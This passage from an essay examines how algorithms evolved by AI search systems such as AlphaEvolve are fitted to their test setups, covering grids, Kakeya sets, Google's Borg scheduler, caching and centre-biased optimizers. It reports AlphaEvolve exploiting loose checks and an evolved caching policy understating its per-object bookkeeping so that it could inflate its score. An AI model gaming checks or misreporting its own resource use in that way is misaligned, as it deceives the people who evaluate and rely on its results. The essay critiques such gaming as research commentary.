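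This program is useless for any other grid, but its result is still valid. A short script can check all 165 ways to choose three of the 11 rows and confirm that no three rows have ones in the same three columns. Earlier work had proved that no such grid can contain more than 116 ones, so this grid's 116 is the maximum.

Even a wrong explanation in the code does not invalidate the result here. The program for 12 rows and 22 columns builds 11 of the rows by shifting two patterns, one for each half of the grid. According to a comment, any two of these rows share at most two ones in each half, but they share three in the right half. The grid is still valid because any three of these rows share exactly two ones across both halves.

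Fitting to the setup is also legitimate in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. One program that Novikov and colleagues evolved has one schedule that repeats every 2,000 steps and another that repeats every quarter of the run. The fixed 2,000 would be suspicious in an algorithm for general use, but this program's output is a list of multiplications that anyone can verify by expanding it algebraically.

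The check has to be exact, though. Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half numbers so that small numerical errors couldn't pass as a solution. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and found that it exploited loose checks (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). For example, if a condition that should hold everywhere was tested only at a finite number of points, a candidate could satisfy it at those points and violate it between them.

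### One size or every size

Georgiev and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AlphaEvolve. In search mode, the goal is to find a good object of one fixed size, such as a packing of 11 shapes. Each evolved program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. The final object often comes from a chain of programs, where early ones make large improvements and later ones fine-tune. A program in this chain may work well only from one starting point and with one time limit, which is fine because nobody will run it again.

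In generalizer mode, the goal is a program that works for every size $n$, and the score is an average over many sizes. One of the problems concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The points have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to $p-1$, and arithmetic wraps around at a prime number $p$. The aim is to use as few of the $p^3$ points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

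$$\frac{p^3}{4} + \frac{7p^2}{8} - \frac{1}{8}$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 13$, that is 697 of 2,197 points.

The construction contains the number $(p-1)/4$, which is 3 when $p = 13$. A search that scored only this prime could have returned a program with 3 hard-coded and the same score. Scoring many primes favors the formula over the constant, just as scoring several horizons would favor $T/2$ over 500.

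A good average score over many primes doesn't prove that the construction works for all of them. Georgiev and colleagues gave it to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a proof. Another system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. Because the proof covers every prime, it doesn't matter which ones the search used.

Generalizer mode alone doesn't prevent fitting. In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve reproduced a published construction and slightly improved on it, partly with tricks that happen to work for small primes. Georgiev and colleagues also found that programs generalized better when the prompts showed earlier solutions only for small $n$.

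In game solving, fitting to the setup is legitimate when the goal is a strategy for one small game, because a computer can calculate that strategy's exploitability exactly. Someone who needs a strategy for Leduc poker can run VAD-CFR with different thresholds, measure the exploitability of each result and keep the best one. A fitted constant matters more in a game too large for this calculation, because the user has to trust the algorithm.

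### A scheduler for Google's data centers

Specialization can also be the whole point of an algorithm that people run every day. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no further job can use them. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to write a rule that ranks the available machines for each job:

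$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room, and the last two favor machines where the job needs equal shares of both.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 10 GB free scores about −4.6, because the job would leave it with 6 cores but only 2 GB.

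Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity". They evolved it in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent workloads that the search hadn't used. It beat the existing rule, so Google introduced it in all its data centers. Measurements after the rollout showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

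Testing on later workloads was the right check because the rule only had to handle Google's future jobs. Google didn't need to test it on another company's jobs. The production measurements are even stronger evidence because they come from where the rule is used. They don't show that the rule would save 0.7% elsewhere, and Google would need to repeat the test if its mix of jobs changed substantially.

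The rule might still transfer reasonably well. It contains no thresholds, and it uses only ratios, so switching from gigabytes to megabytes doesn't affect its results. If it is fitted to Google's workloads, the fitting is in which terms it includes and the equal weights it gives them.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was impressed by Google's efficiency gains but wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that too little information was available to evaluate them in depth. He also asked for the number of attempts, the computing and human time spent, and the mathematical problems on which the system had found no improvement. The number of attempts matters less for the scheduler than for most evolved programs, because the scheduler's gain was measured after the rule was chosen, so selection can't have inflated it.

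Specialized algorithms are common in computer systems. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 caching algorithms, which decide what to keep in fast storage, on recorded workloads from 106 customers. No algorithm was best for even half of them, and the leading algorithms changed with the size of the cache. A company that knows its workload therefore has good reason to evolve a caching algorithm for it. Algorithms evolved this way in *Vulcan* reduced the share of failed lookups by up to half compared with existing ones.

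But a policy fitted to a recording of one customer's traffic still needs a test on that customer's later traffic, because the two differ. Specialization doesn't excuse reward hacking either. In a preliminary search by Dwivedula and colleagues, the best policy reported using 16 bytes of bookkeeping per stored object, but it was one of several evolved policies that used more, up to 40 bytes. The cache therefore held more objects than its capacity allowed, which inflated the score.

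### An exponent of 30

People also fit constants to tests. The 30 in the name of HS-PCFR+(30), a human-designed game solver, is a starting exponent that Zhang and colleagues chose by experiment. They tried values from 10 to 50 in a related algorithm and compared the results after 1,000 iterations. Thirty was best in Kuhn poker, but 15 was better in one version of Goofspiel.

They wanted a large exponent so that early strategies would keep losing influence quickly for more iterations. The factor that shrinks the accumulated average at each iteration rises to 0.9 within 19 iterations with the usual exponent of 2, but takes 272 iterations with a schedule that starts at 30. However, this reasoning supports 25 or 40 about as well as 30.

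Their convergence proof gives no reason to choose 30 either. The worst-case bound is proportional to $U+1$, where $U$ is the largest exponent used, so it is about ten times as large for 30 as for 2. The proof guarantees that the algorithm converges, but only the experiments support such a large exponent.

It would therefore be unfair to fault the choice of 500 merely because nobody derived it. The important difference is that Zhang and colleagues give readers more to check. They test their schedules in longer runs and show how different starting exponents perform, and they don't claim that their schedules are optimal for any specific game. Readers of the VAD-CFR paper can compare 500 only with no warm start.

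### Optimizers that drift to the middle

Human designers have also produced much worse cases of fitting. Many general-purpose optimizers look for the lowest point of a function by trying inputs and moving toward the better ones. Researchers often test them on a standard set of functions, most of which have their lowest point at the origin, in the center of the search region. An optimizer that multiplies every coordinate by 0.9 at each step will shrink a coordinate from 100 to less than 0.0000001 in 200 steps, without using any information about the function.

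In 2022, Jakub Kůdela drew attention to this flaw in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), he tested 90 optimizers published between 1987 and 2022. He ran each on 13 functions, moved the functions by 10% of the search range, and ran it again. He counted an optimizer as biased toward the center if its error typically became more than ten times as large. By this measure, 47 of the 90 were biased, the earliest from 2012.

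The bias can change a ranking. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026), Harris Hawks Optimization, one of the 47, came first on a set of centered functions but last when the same functions were shifted and rotated. It ranked in the lower half on three engineering problems.

Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, applied a five-variable version of this test to 325 human-designed optimizers and 312 written by language models. It flagged 46% of the human-designed optimizers but only 2% of the generated ones. Most of the generated optimizers had won searches on newer benchmarks, which usually place the lowest point away from the center, so a bias toward the center would rarely have helped them. The difference therefore doesn't show that language models are less prone to fitting.

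Xu, Zhong and Yu also ran 40 searches of their own, with 200 candidates each. Half of the searches used centered functions, and the other half used functions whose lowest point moved at random for every run. In tests with ten variables, 5 of the 20 winners from centered searches were biased, compared with none of the 20 from the other searches. After correction for testing at two numbers of variables, the difference could still be due to chance ($p = 0.094$).

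The history of the runs is better evidence, though it involves few cases. A biased program took the lead in six of the centered searches, and in five of those it survived to the end. One also took the lead in three of the other searches, but none of these survived. The model apparently proposed biased code in both settings, and centering the functions allowed that code to survive. Selection could have preserved the threshold of 500 in the same way, even if the model first wrote it by default.

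Such a constant can look harmless, as it does in one of the biased winners. The search region runs from −5 to 5, and the program limits the speed of each moving candidate to 5, so a candidate at the edge that moves inward at full speed lands exactly on the center. When Xu, Zhong and Yu changed the limit to 4.7, the program's score fell from 0.74 to 0.42 on centered functions but stayed at 0.39 on shifted ones, on a scale where 1 is best. An ablation on centered functions alone would have made the limit of 5 look essential.

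Referring to the center can be legitimate, because the middle is a sensible place to start a search when the lowest point could be anywhere. Another winner started there, and starting it at a random point instead reduced its score on shifted functions from 0.50 to 0.23. Xu, Zhong and Yu therefore ask whether a piece of code still helps after the lowest point moves. For VAD-CFR, the equivalent question is whether a threshold of 500 still helps, and by how much, when the horizon changes.

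### What changes when a language model writes the code

The number of candidates is the clearest difference. Zhang and colleagues compared a few starting exponents, while a search loop can compare thousands of programs with a dozen or more constants each. But research communities also select from many attempts. Kůdela mentions a catalog of more than 250 nature-inspired optimizers, and nobody knows how many others their designers tried and dropped. A search loop stores its candidates, so its users could easily report how many there were, but few do.

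Persuasive explanations are not new either. One of the most strongly biased optimizers in Kůdela's test was the Runge Kutta Optimizer, named after a method for solving equations. Its designers had criticized other optimizers for relying on metaphors and biased tests, and presented theirs as mathematically founded. Its error typically grew by a factor of about 74,000 when Kůdela moved the test functions.

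Language models readily produce such explanations, giving almost every constant a sensible name and a comment. People then add their own. Li and colleagues write that the warm start keeps "high-variance exploration noise" out of the average. But their algorithms are deterministic, so there is no random noise to remove, only poor early strategies. The explanation makes the constant seem better supported than it is.

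These differences call for more disclosure and testing when a search loop writes the code, but they don't justify a different standard of proof for human-written and generated algorithms.

### Matching the claim to the setup

A result can be fitted to its setup and still support a true claim, as long as the claim doesn't reach beyond that setup:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This grid has 116 ones and satisfies the condition | A direct check of the grid |
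| This construction works for every prime of a certain type | A proof |
| This rule saves resources in Google's data centers | Later workloads and production measurements |
| VAD-CFR has the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 iterations | Runs of 1,000 iterations on those games |
| VAD-CFR is a better game-solving algorithm | Runs at other horizons and payoff scales, and on more kinds of games |

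Li and colleagues have the evidence for the fourth claim, and it would remain true whatever anyone discovered about the threshold of 500. Even if the best threshold at 10,000 iterations turned out to be 5,000, VAD-CFR would still have won on those 15 games at 1,000 iterations. Someone who plans to run 1,000 iterations on a similar game has good reason to try VAD-CFR.

Nobody has published the evidence that the last claim needs. Readers can easily mistake one claim for the other, because the paper gives the fixed horizon in its experiments section but not in its abstract. The abstract calls the algorithm "consistently competitive" across the 18 games, and adding "after 1,000 iterations" would make that sentence match the experiments.
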